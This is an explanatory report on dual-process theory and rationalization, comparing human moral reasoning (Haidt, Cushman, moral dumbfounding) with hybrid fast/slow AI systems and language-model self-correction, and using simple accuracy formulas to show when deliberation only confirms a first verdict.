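# When slow deliberation only rationalizes the first verdict

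## Fast verdicts, slow deliberation and the signal that links them

Dual-process theory is the view in psychology that people think in two ways, one fast, automatic and nearly effortless, the other slow, deliberate and demanding. Slow thinking often catches the errors of fast thinking, as the usual account says, but a person can also spend the extra time building a case for the answer that came to mind first, which psychologists call rationalization. Rationalization can also happen in an AI system that answers quickly and reasons at length only when something signals a need.

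Three terms apply to both people and machines. The *fast verdict* is the first judgment, made without explicit steps. *Slow deliberation* is step-by-step reasoning that follows the fast verdict or replaces it. The *trigger* is the signal that starts the deliberation, such as low confidence or a clash between two first impressions.

### Two kinds of thinking

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, popularized the labels System 1 (fast) and System 2 (slow) in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, though many researchers write Type 1 and Type 2 instead. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates the difference with a game in which people win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. People often choose the large tray because it has more red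 marbles, although the chance of drawing one is 9%, compared with 10% for the small tray. Choosing correctly requires attending to the ratio, which the traditional theory attributes to System 2.

Older theories gave a circular account of what starts System 2, or slow thinking, because if it monitors fast thinking and steps in when needed, it must already be running to decide whether to start. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think*, avoid this circularity with a three-stage model. A problem first cues several quick responses at once, some of which come to mind more easily than others. A low-level check then detects whether those responses conflict. If it detects no conflict, the reasoner accepts the easiest response after a cursory look. If it detects one, serious deliberation begins. The reasoner may then suppress the first response in favour of another, which the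 psychologists call decoupling, or rationalize, justifying and elaborating the first response without seriously considering its rival.

Pennycook and colleagues use a problem about Paul, a man drawn at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul lives in a posh suburb, speaks well and invests a lot of time in his career. He is more likely to be a nurse given the numbers, but the description fits the stereotype of a doctor, and most people answer "doctor". In earlier experiments by De Neys and Glumicic, people who gave the stereotyped answer to such problems took longer than they did on matched problems in which the numbers and description agreed. Pennycook and colleagues think these people were probably rationalizing, or at least weighing the stereotype against the numbers, but response times can't show which.

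De Neys questions the assumption that fast thinking can't reach some answers. Experimenters have asked people for a quick answer and then let them think again. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews research in which the vast majority of people who ended on the analytical answer had already given it the first time. So a correct answer after long deliberation is poor evidence that the deliberation corrected an initial mistake.

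The standard example in moral psychology is whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. In Joshua Greene's dual-process model, people intuitively reject the killing, but slow thinking about consequences can override that reaction. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, reasoning mostly serves intuition. Haidt (2001), in *Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, holds that intuitions directly cause moral judgments and that reasoning usually comes afterward. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now grants that such dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but maintains, chiefly on evidence from patients with brain lesions, that two distinct processes produce the conflicting responses.

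### A machine that decides when to think

Engineers have borrowed the arrangement. Suppose a hospital wants software to rule on difficult requests, and a doctor asks whether she may tell a patient's sister about a hereditary disease that the patient wants to keep secret. A hybrid system would handle the request like this:

1. The fast component, a model trained on past judgments, reads the case and returns a verdict with a confidence: "impermissible, 0.64".
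2. The trigger compares 0.64 with a threshold that the designers chose, say 0.80. Above the threshold, the system would issue the verdict and stop.
3. Since 0.64 falls short, the slow component starts. It takes explicit principles, such as confidentiality and the duty to prevent serious harm, applies them to the facts and writes out an argument. In many designs it has the fast verdict in front of it while it does so.
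4. The system issues whatever verdict the argument ends on.

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) is a well-documented architecture of this kind. Booch and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and a group around IBM Research has developed it since. They have tested it on navigation and planning, not on moral questions, but its parts correspond to fast verdicts, slow deliberation and a signal that links them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes fast solvers that answer from past experience, in a time that does not grow with the size of the problem. Each passes its solution and a confidence level to a metacognitive module, which monitors the other components and chooses between them. Slow solvers run only when this module calls them. The module works in two phases. The first takes little computation and accepts the fast solution if time or memory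 is short, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise, a more careful second phase estimates what a slow solver would add, and calls one only if the expected gain outweighs the expected use of resources.

Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, turned this into a working algorithm for an agent crossing a nine-by-nine grid. Every move costs 4 points, breaking a constraint costs 50 and reaching the goal earns 10. The module looks beyond the fast solver's move if the system has little experience of the current square, if the route so far is going worse than usual, or if the fast solver's confidence is at or below a set threshold. After an early period in which it chooses at random, to gather experience of the slow solver, it calls that solver when

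(expected reward of slow solver − expected reward of fast move) ÷ expected cost > threshold,

where the cost is the time the slow solver should need divided by the time remaining, and must not exceed 1. The system began by relying mostly on the slow solver and shifted to the fast one as experience accumulated. It earned more reward and took less time overall than a system with only one kind of solver.

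On a grid, that shift is safe enough because a bad habit loses points, but a moral verdict has no score that would expose one. The design also allows the slow solver to improve the fast one. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes how solutions that a slow solver produces or validates can be used for this purpose. If the slow solver merely approved whatever it received, this loop would raise the fast solver's confidence in its mistakes.

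### A silent trigger and an idle deliberation

If the fast component assigns 0.97 confidence to a mistaken verdict, a trigger that fires only below 0.80 won't start deliberation, and the mistake will stand. How often this happens depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured this with small decision models in the video game *Doom*. The models chose among commands such as attacking, collecting an item or opening a door, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers. Five models with no training on the game scored between 54% and 60% on 600 of these questions. Bailo also measured their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Although the models were about equally accurate, their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, so confidence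 would be a much more reliable trigger for some than for others.

Even the model that scored 0.89 fell to 0.72 when Bailo shuffled the order of the options. When he kept the original order but compared only answers from the same kind of situation, it fell to 0.52, about chance. The model was less confident in the kinds of situation it handled badly, but among answers from the same kind of situation, its confidence did not separate right from wrong. Good calibration would not fix this, because a model that reports 0.6 confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no way to tell which cases need a second look.

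In people, too, the signal that triggers deliberation can fail to occur. Pennycook and colleagues cite an experiment by Mevel and co-workers, on problems like the marble trays, in which 44% of participants were no less confident in their biased answers than in their answers to problems without conflict.

Deliberation can also fail after it has been triggered. Confidence is low, so the slow component runs, lays out principles and applies them, but it returns to a fast verdict that it should have overturned. The rest of this report is about this failure. It is harder to spot than a trigger that doesn't fire, because it produces a page of reasoning that looks like a review. The obvious repair is to make deliberation easier to trigger, but even running it on every case won't change any verdicts if it only ever endorses the fast one.

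Rationalization is reasoning that would have backed the first verdict whether or not it was right. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove rationalization, because a correct verdict should survive deliberation. Deliberation can also be useless without being rationalization. In Bailo's game, the slow component, once given the information that some doors need keys, mistakenly treated ordinary doors as locked because the description it received didn't distinguish between them.

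### Language models in both roles

Most current work on the machine side of this problem uses language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

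P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, use a familiar puzzle to show where quick prediction goes wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the ball's price is ten cents, which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, frequently gave, but the right answer is five cents. Researchers found that models often do better when a prompt asks them to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers then began training models, known as reasoning models, to produce long chains of thought by default. Many current models let the user turn this "thinking" off or choose how much of it the model does.

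With that setting, one model can fill both roles in a hybrid. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) built a version of SOFAI in which the fast solver was IBM's Granite 3.3 with thinking off, and one of the slow solvers tested was the same Granite with thinking on. The metacognitive module decided when to call the slow solver by checking the fast solver's answers, not its confidence. For graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, the module counted the links that the fast solver had got right, sent back the errors and called the slow solver if repeated attempts failed or stalled. For faulty computer code, it ran tests. The hospital's question about the sister has no such check, so a moral hybrid has to rely on something like confidence.

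The same experiments also tested what information the slow solver should receive. In the SOFAI design of 2021, the fast solution goes to the metacognitive module, and the slow solver works on the problem itself. Khandelwal and colleagues tried giving the slow solver the problem alone, the problem with the best failed attempt, or the full history of attempts and feedback. On graph colouring, the problem alone worked best, and earlier attempts often made results worse. On debugging, earlier attempts helped. They conjecture that a failed attempt helps when the repair is local and hurts when the whole solution may need rebuilding. A moral verdict that rests on a misreading of the case seems closer to graph colouring, though they did not test one. The attempts their slow solver received had also already failed a check, an advantage that a moral reasoner lacks. When a user simply asks a model to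 reconsider its answer in the same conversation, the fast verdict is always part of the input, and nothing shows whether it is right.

Halimeh and colleagues describe the comparison with human thinking as functional, meaning that it covers how the models behave but not how they compute. People shift between fast and slow thinking as a situation demands, whereas training and settings largely fix how much a model reasons. In their simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents built on six models made 21,600 choices. On average, high reasoning weakened the influence of a preselected product but strengthened the influence of cues about what other people do, so it does not work as a general corrective.

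The analogy is weakest at two points. First, SOFAI's original fast and slow solvers were different programs that went wrong in different ways. When one language model does both jobs, the same weights produce the quick answer and the long argument, so a blind spot acquired in training is likely to affect both. Second, every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. Once the text contains "this is impermissible", the model predicts everything after it based partly on those words, and nothing in the computation marks them as an untested guess. Chain of thought works for the same reason, since later steps can use an earlier result, such as the bat costing $1.05, but they can use a wrong verdict in the same way.

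## What separates rationalizing a verdict from checking it

Suppose the hospital's slow component writes a page about the doctor and the patient's sister and reaches the same verdict as the fast one, "impermissible". Nobody can tell from the page alone whether the component checked the verdict or only collected support for it. That depends on what it would have written if things had been different, which suggests two versions of a counterfactual test.

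The first version changes the facts and keeps the fast verdict, "impermissible". Suppose the disease will kill the sister within a year unless she starts treatment now, the patient would lose nothing by her knowing, and nearly everyone who hears the case agrees that the doctor may tell her. The fast verdict is now wrong. If the slow component receives that verdict and still argues for it, its support is little evidence that a verdict is right. If it concludes "permissible" instead, its conclusion depended on whether the verdict was right, so it was checking the verdict.

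The second version gives the slow component the same facts but changes the first verdict to "permissible, 0.64". If the component's reasoning now concludes "permissible" and ranks the duty to prevent harm above confidentiality, then the first verdict determined the conclusion, and the component chose its principles to fit.

Both versions of the test are needed because an honest checker can still be useless. Someone who adds up a bill with a faulty rule and checks it with the same rule will confirm the wrong total every time. On the first version of the test, this looks like rationalization. But the same person will reject a different total if given one, so they aren't just defending whatever total they start with. They have a blind spot, which protects against error no better than rationalization does but needs a different fix. Hiding the first total might cure a rationalizer, but it wouldn't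 help this person.

Psychologists have run something close to the second version on people. In "choice blindness" experiments, which Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall describe in a reply to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), participants choose between options and the experimenters secretly swap the result. Many participants don't notice, and explain in detail a choice they never made. Others accept the swap but later repeat their original choice, or say they have no idea why they chose as they did. Rationalization therefore comes in degrees, and a reasoner can partly accept a planted verdict.

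### Rationalization and its neighbours

People who rationalize often have something to gain. Ellis and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers who also replied to Cushman, imagine a customer named Dana whose cashier hands her $20 in change instead of $1. Dana tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week anyway. She keeps the money, though she would have thought it plainly wrong for another customer to keep it. If someone refuted one of her reasons, she would find another, because her real motive is the $20. Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that when people use "rationalization" as a criticism, they partly mean that a distorting factor like this one, missing from the stated reasons, is influencing the reasoning. Under the counterfactual test, Dana is rationalizing, but so is a reasoner who has nothing to gain and simply never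 gets away from the first answer.

Reasoning that confirms an earlier verdict can be a real check, though it is easy to mistake for rationalization. A nurse works out a dose in her head as 40 milligrams, recalculates it on paper from the patient's weight, and gets 40 again. The recalculation didn't change her answer, but it would have given a different number if she had made a mistake the first time.

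Explaining an obvious answer is harder to classify as rationalizing or checking. Some people see at once that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs five cents, but can't say why until they stop to think. De Neys, replying to Cushman, counts this as rationalization because the thinking looks for a justification and not for a mistake. But the search for a justification would still fail if the answer were wrong. A five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together, while a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20, so anyone who carefully tries to explain "ten cents" will find that the total is too high, though moral arguments seldom fail so clearly.

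Justifying oneself to others has a different aim, which is to give reasons they will accept. A doctor who has already weighed a case properly may write a note for the hospital's lawyers using the reasons that lawyers accept, and this doesn't make her verdict wrong. Expecting an audience can also change a verdict, though not always for the better. Altay and Mercier cite an experiment in which being asked for reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to do so. Each group moved toward what its own culture would find easy to accept.

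Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did something. The choice-blindness participants who explained a choice they never made were confabulating. They were wrong about the past, but a person can be wrong about where a verdict came from and still go on to test it well. A liar knows the real reason and gives a false one. A doctor is lying if she refuses to call the sister because she dreads the conversation, knows this, and tells the ethics board that confidentiality forbids the call. If she had talked herself into believing that confidentiality forbids it, she would be rationalizing.

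### What a confirmation is worth

With enough cases, the difference between rationalization and scrutiny shows up in the numbers. Take verdicts with only two possible answers, such as permissible and impermissible. Let *a* be the share of fast verdicts that are right. Let cR be the confirmation rate for right verdicts, meaning the share of them that deliberation leaves standing, and cW the confirmation rate for wrong ones. A case can end well in two ways: the fast verdict was right and deliberation confirmed it, or it was wrong and deliberation overturned it. So

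final accuracy = a·cR + (1 − a)(1 − cW)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use the same formula for language models that review their own answers. Their confidence level is the share of right answers the model keeps, and their critique score is the share of wrong answers it corrects.

How much a confirmation should reassure anyone depends on how often deliberation confirms right verdicts (cR) and how often it confirms wrong ones (cW). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a confirmed verdict is right equal the odds before deliberation multiplied by the likelihood ratio, cR/cW. If deliberation confirms right and wrong verdicts equally often, the ratio is 1 and the confirmation is no evidence that the verdict is right, even if the reasoning is well written.

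Here is an invented example. A trigger sends 1,000 cases to deliberation, and the fast verdict is right in 700 of them.

| | Near rubber stamp | Working check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate, right verdicts (cR) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Confirmation rate, wrong verdicts (cW) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Right verdicts confirmed / overturned | 686 / 14 | 630 / 70 |
| Wrong verdicts confirmed / overturned | 285 / 15 | 120 / 180 |
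| Final accuracy | 70.1% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| Confirmed verdicts that are right | 70.6% | 84% |
| Flip rate | 2.9% | 25% |

In 1,000 deliberations, the near rubber stamp produced a net gain of one right verdict. Its confirmed verdicts warrant about half a percentage point more trust than its raw ones. Real systems can do worse. Yang and colleagues found that on a set of yes/no questions, one older model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, kept 98.8% of its right answers and 98.8% of its wrong ones. However, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that newer models generally gain from reviewing their work.

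The flip rate is the share of cases in which deliberation changes the verdict. A low flip rate alone does not show that deliberation is doing nothing, because most of the first verdicts may have been right. At a second hypothetical hospital, the fast component is right in 970 of 1,000 triggered cases, and deliberation overturns 24 of the 30 wrong verdicts and 5 of the 970 right ones. The flip rate is 2.9%, the same as for the near rubber stamp, but here deliberation corrects four in five errors and raises accuracy from 97% to 98.9%.

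A high flip rate does not prove that a check is working, either. Deciding the final verdict by coin toss would flip half the cases and bring accuracy down to 50%, however accurate the fast component was. On two collections of mathematics problems, *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods made models revise often but still left their final accuracy poor.

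Comparing accuracy before and after deliberation shows the net change, but not how often deliberation corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with published results for GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right at first and 183 after reviewing its answers. Those totals fit equally well whether GPT-4 corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after the review.

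Even a working check can do harm if the fast component is good enough. For deliberation to help, the errors it fixes must outnumber the right verdicts it spoils:

(1 − a)(1 − cW) > a(1 − cR)

Reitich points out that improving accuracy through deliberation quickly gets harder as first accuracy rises. If 75% of first answers are right, deliberation must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, it must do so at more than nineteen times the rate. The working check in the table neither raises nor lowers accuracy when about 86% of first answers are right. If 95% were right, it would cut accuracy to 88.5%. This is a reason to have a trigger, because a good one sends deliberation the cases where the fast component is least accurate.

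Repeating a weak deliberation adds little accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula round after round, assuming that the two rates stay constant, which its experiments supported. Accuracy then moves toward the break-even point and levels off there. That point is again about 86% for the working check, but 71.4% for the near rubber stamp, so even unlimited rounds of the latter would add only about 1.4 points to the original 70%.

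These sums require an answer key, which moral questions rarely have. A tester can partly get around this by giving the slow component each case twice, once with the verdict "permissible" and once with "impermissible". At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, so whenever deliberation confirms both, it has confirmed a wrong one. If it does so in 80% of cases, then cW for planted verdicts is at least 80%, regardless of which verdicts are right. The rate for a system's own mistakes could be higher if its two components share blind spots.

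### Conclusions written before their arguments

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The boxes carry imperfect signs of their contents. For instance, a box with a diamond is more likely to have a blue stamp and perhaps never has a shiny surface. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes and only then writes down an estimate, an 85% probability that box B holds the diamond.

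Both sheets favour box B, but they are evidence of different things. The arguer's conclusion shows only who paid more. Of all the situations in which an arguer might write that conclusion, the diamond is in box B in some fixed share, and nothing the arguer adds higher up the page can change that share. The inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, so different signs would have led to a different number at the bottom. In the terms used above, the arguer confirms every verdict, right or wrong, so final accuracy equals *a*.

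A rationalized verdict is therefore exactly as good as whatever produced it. Yudkowsky's other example is a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons the car might be fine, to avoid paying for new brakes. The rule that decided the matter was "Never repair anything expensive", and the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is. *Against the Bottom Line*, a discussion of the essay, likewise notes that a first answer might come from physics, the car's manual or a Ouija board, which are not equally reliable. Rationalizing the manual's answer doesn't make it any less reliable, but if the manual was wrong, the driver won't find out by thinking.

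A clever arguer's case is still weak evidence for its conclusion because, as the blogger dkl9 (2023) observes in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a convincing case is usually harder to make for a falsehood. The same is true of private rationalizing. As Ellis and Schwitzgebel note, Dana might have handed back the money if she had failed to think of a passable excuse. The more easily a reasoner is satisfied, the weaker this evidence is, and it is very weak for a reasoner who can write a fluent argument on either side of almost any case.

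Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution about one's own thinking. Calling an opponent a clever arguer doesn't refute their claim, because a clever arguer may still be right.

### When inventing reasons is useful

If a rationalized verdict is as good as its source, rationalization looks better when the source is good. Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, defends rationalization on roughly this basis. He defines it as acting, then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopting them. He notes that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms. None of these works by weighing beliefs and desires, but natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped them, so they carry information that the person may not have explicitly.

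An infant who backs away from a steep drop does so by instinct, with no belief about heights. If it then explains its retreat by concluding that heights are dangerous, it will be wrong about why it retreated but right about heights. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Once the information is a belief, the person can apply it more widely than instinct alone allows. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of them toxic. If a mother who merely follows the custom concludes from her own behaviour that this seafood is dangerous, she can work out that she shouldn't feed it to the sick either.

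Cushman describes the inference as planning run backwards. A model of rational action gives the probability of an act, given someone's desires and beliefs. Bayes' rule inverts it:

P(desires, beliefs | act) ∝ P(act | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The last term stands for how plausible the beliefs and desires were to begin with. Because of this term, a person who recoils from a snake doesn't conclude that snakes shoot crossbows, even though that belief would explain the recoil.

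The journal published replies beside the paper, and many of the commentators doubt that ordinary rationalization works like this. D'Cruz describes a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would cause her unbearable anxiety. His belief comes from wishful thinking, not from a well-adapted instinct, and it will mislead him when he plans what to do next. Quilty-Dunn thinks rationalization mainly protects self-esteem, and cites research in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to credit cows with emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Dahl and Waltzer think rationalization is rare. In one of Cushman's main examples, experimenters tricked people into believing they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and their liking for the supposed choice rose by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Dahl and Waltzer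 add that when researchers interviewed the Fijian mothers, most already believed the forbidden foods were risky.

In his response, Cushman accepts at least two kinds of rationalization: a self-serving kind, which makes a person look good and generally worsens reasoning, and a self-benefitting kind, which extracts information and generally improves it. He suspects that they may share a mechanism. He also argues that laboratory effects ought to be small, because the experimenters assign the "choice" at random and people can learn nothing from a random choice. That is a fair point about the experiments, but it leaves the self-benefitting kind without much direct evidence, and he grants that how often it happens is still an open question.

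The defence supports a triggered second look less than it might seem to. The formula takes the act as given and finds beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. Because the calculation assumes the act was sensible, its result can't also be evidence for the act. A hospital could reasonably extract a principle from ten thousand past verdicts by good judges and try it on new cases. But it couldn't use a principle extracted from one doubtful verdict as grounds for trusting that verdict, because it would be counting the same evidence twice.

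The trigger fires when confidence is low, which is an imperfect sign that the fast component's training covers the case badly. Its verdict deserves the least deference in such cases. Cushman similarly allows that a person who jumps at a rubber snake will probably dismiss the jump as a misfire rather than conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But he leaves open how a mind decides which of its systems to trust when they disagree, and making that decision is the whole purpose of a second look. His argument also doesn't establish that an inherited norm is morally right. He measures usefulness by biological fitness, and he agrees with Jesse Graham, another of his critics, that many well-established traditions have been abhorrent.

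### The case against triggered deliberation

The worry about a second look that only rationalizes can now be stated as an argument in five steps:

1. The fast verdict is in place before deliberation begins.
2. The verdict steers the search for reasons.
3. The written reasons do not show that it did.
4. Deliberation therefore seldom overturns wrong verdicts.
5. So triggering deliberation adds little protection against them.

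Step 1 is true by design wherever the slow component receives the fast verdict. It is less obvious for a language model that reasons before it answers, because it depends on whether the model's internal state already contains an answer it has committed to. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, since the nurse also had a number in her head when she picked up her pencil. Step 3 concerns whether the reasons reveal the steering, which would let a reader discount them.

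Step 4 is the claim that cW is close to 1. A shared blind spot could make it true even if the first three steps were false. It could also be false when those steps are true, if the search for reasons found nothing often enough when the verdict was wrong. Step 5 then follows by arithmetic. Deliberation can correct at most a share (1 − a)(1 − cW) of the triggered cases. For the near rubber stamp, that share was 15 in 1,000, and it was nearly cancelled out by the 14 correct verdicts that deliberation made wrong. The other 285 wrong verdicts were left unchanged, with a page of reasons supporting each.

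## The claim that moral reasoning works like a defence lawyer

Jonathan Haidt thinks people who have to justify a moral verdict usually reason like a defence lawyer, who builds a case without first asking whether the client is innocent. In his view, intuition supplies the verdict and reasoning then finds arguments for it. If he is right, two steps of the argument against triggered deliberation hold for people: the first verdict steers the search for reasons, and the search seldom overturns that verdict.

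Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn an inference. He defines moral reasoning as conscious work on information about people to reach a moral judgment, where the person is aware of at least some of the steps. He counts both as thinking, so he is not contrasting thought with emotion.

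Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model connects intuition, judgment and reasoning through six links, some within one person and others between two people. Suppose a doctor on an ethics board hears that a colleague has told a patient's sister about a hereditary disease against the patient's wishes.

1. *Intuitive judgment.* It strikes her at once as wrong.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She searches for arguments that support this verdict.
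3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She puts her arguments to another board member. If they move him, they do so by setting off a new intuition in him and not by force of logic.
4. *Social persuasion.* He moves towards her view simply because he likes her and she has taken a side.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* She reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her own intuition.
6. *Private reflection.* She imagines being the sister, which sets off a second intuition against the first. She then follows the stronger one, or chooses between them by a rule.

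Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment and the last two are rare, though he makes a partial exception for philosophers. Reasoned judgment happens mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. If the intuition is strong, a person who reasons to a different verdict and states it usually still feels the first one.

Haidt offers this as a hypothesis about how people judge, not as advice on how they should. He says that much of his evidence comes from outside moral psychology, and he agrees with critics of intuition that following it can lead to disastrous public policy. He also gives reasoning a role. Links 3 and 4 let one person's arguments and verdicts change another person's judgment, and he cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as a case where words made listeners see segregation differently. In *The New Synthesis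 in Moral Psychology* (2007), he gives intuition "primacy (but not dictatorship)" and holds that most moral change comes from social interaction. He also admits there that nobody had data on how people revise their first moral judgments in everyday life.

### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt begins with evidence that people judge quickly. They start to evaluate a word or a face within about a quarter of a second, and they form nearly the same impression of a stranger after watching for five seconds as after a much longer look. He infers that moral judgment, like other judgment, relies mostly on a fast process. He argues that psychologists overlooked this because they studied morality through interviews in which a stranger challenges every answer, which makes people reason far more than they normally would.

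Haidt's second reason is that people want to agree with their friends and protect their view of themselves, so they look for evidence mainly on the side they prefer. He allows that moral reasoning can be objective, but only when a person has enough time and mental capacity, wants to be accurate, and has no earlier verdict to defend and no such motive. A triggered second look doesn't meet these conditions if the person already has a verdict to defend.

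The third argument concerns what people can know about their own minds. In an experiment from 1966, people took electric shocks, some of them after swallowing a placebo that they believed would cause palpitations. Those who had taken the pill apparently blamed it for their symptoms, and tolerated four times as much shock. Only a quarter of them said that they had thought about the pill in this way. Others invented explanations, such as having got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. Haidt's argument then runs as follows:

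1. People cannot observe the process that produces an intuitive verdict.
2. Someone who asks them to explain the verdict therefore gets a plausible theory and not a memory.
3. Their culture supplies a stock of such theories, for instance that unprovoked harm is bad.
4. So a close match between people's reasons and their verdicts doesn't show that the reasons came first.

Young children illustrate the last two steps. They will say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished", but they also say it would still be wrong if nobody punished it.

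Finally, Haidt points to evidence that moral conduct is tied more closely to emotion than to reasoning. Skill in moral reasoning predicts good behaviour only weakly once researchers allow for intelligence. Psychopaths can reason well and know the rules, but they feel little for their victims. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, still know right from wrong but lose much of their emotional response, and they make disastrous decisions in real life.

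These arguments are better evidence that intuition usually comes first than that reasoning rarely changes anything afterward. A judgment that starts within a quarter of a second may still take an hour to finish. The evidence about conduct is also indirect, since someone can reach a sound verdict and not act on it. Haidt himself reports that patients with the brain damage handled hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a later study in which six such patients were more willing than healthy people to endorse acts such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. That suggests emotion affects verdicts as well as conduct, though the group was very small.

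### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the lawyer comparison comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They predict emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many end by saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people stick to a moral verdict after admitting they have no reason left for it.

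Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, a 29-page report from Lund University, gave the phenomenon its name after interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. A set of lecture notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, describes the design. The interviews used five tasks:

- The control was the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The psychologists expected it to encourage analysis.
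- Two stories described offensive acts that the psychologists had written to be harmless. One was about Julie and Mark. The other was about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research.
- Two tasks involved no moral question. The experimenter asked students to drink juice after a sterilized cockroach had been in it, or offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls, with a note that the contract wasn't binding.

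The experimenter argued against each answer, then gave the student a questionnaire about confusion, confidence and gut feeling. Statements from students that they couldn't explain themselves were least common on the Heinz dilemma, which served as the control, and significantly more common on the incest, cannibalism and soul tasks. Anyone may run out of arguments against a determined opponent, but the comparison with the control shows that this happened more with some questions than with others.

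Stanley (2019) recounts that 20% of the students initially said Julie and Mark's act was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Writers usually cite the 68% who still condemned it, but the change of 12 percentage points, about four students, is also informative because it came from another person's arguments, the more likely route to a changed verdict in Haidt's model. Even then, most students kept their verdicts.

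Björklund and Haidt later mentioned a second study but didn't report it in full. Half the students did a distracting task during the interview. The task left them dumbfounded more often, but it changed neither their verdicts nor how easily the experimenter could persuade them. If the students had reasoned their way to their verdicts, the distraction should have affected the verdicts too.

In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt describes some people as puzzled and flustered when they can't explain their judgment. Others are "comfortably dumbfounded", a phrase from his student Scott Murphy, and calmly say that they can't explain it and that it's just wrong.

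Strictly speaking, a dumbfounded person has failed to rationalize, because they end up without a reason for their verdict. The interviews still matter to the lawyer comparison because a verdict that survives the refutation of every argument for it probably didn't rest on those arguments. If nobody had argued back, the student would have presented them as the basis for the verdict.

### Whether the students had really run out of reasons

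That inference fails if the students still had reasons they had stopped mentioning. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people don't believe the story. They ran three studies with American undergraduates.

In the first study, 24 students rated how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret scored 83 on average. The claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship scored about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20. Every student found at least one of the assurances hard to believe.

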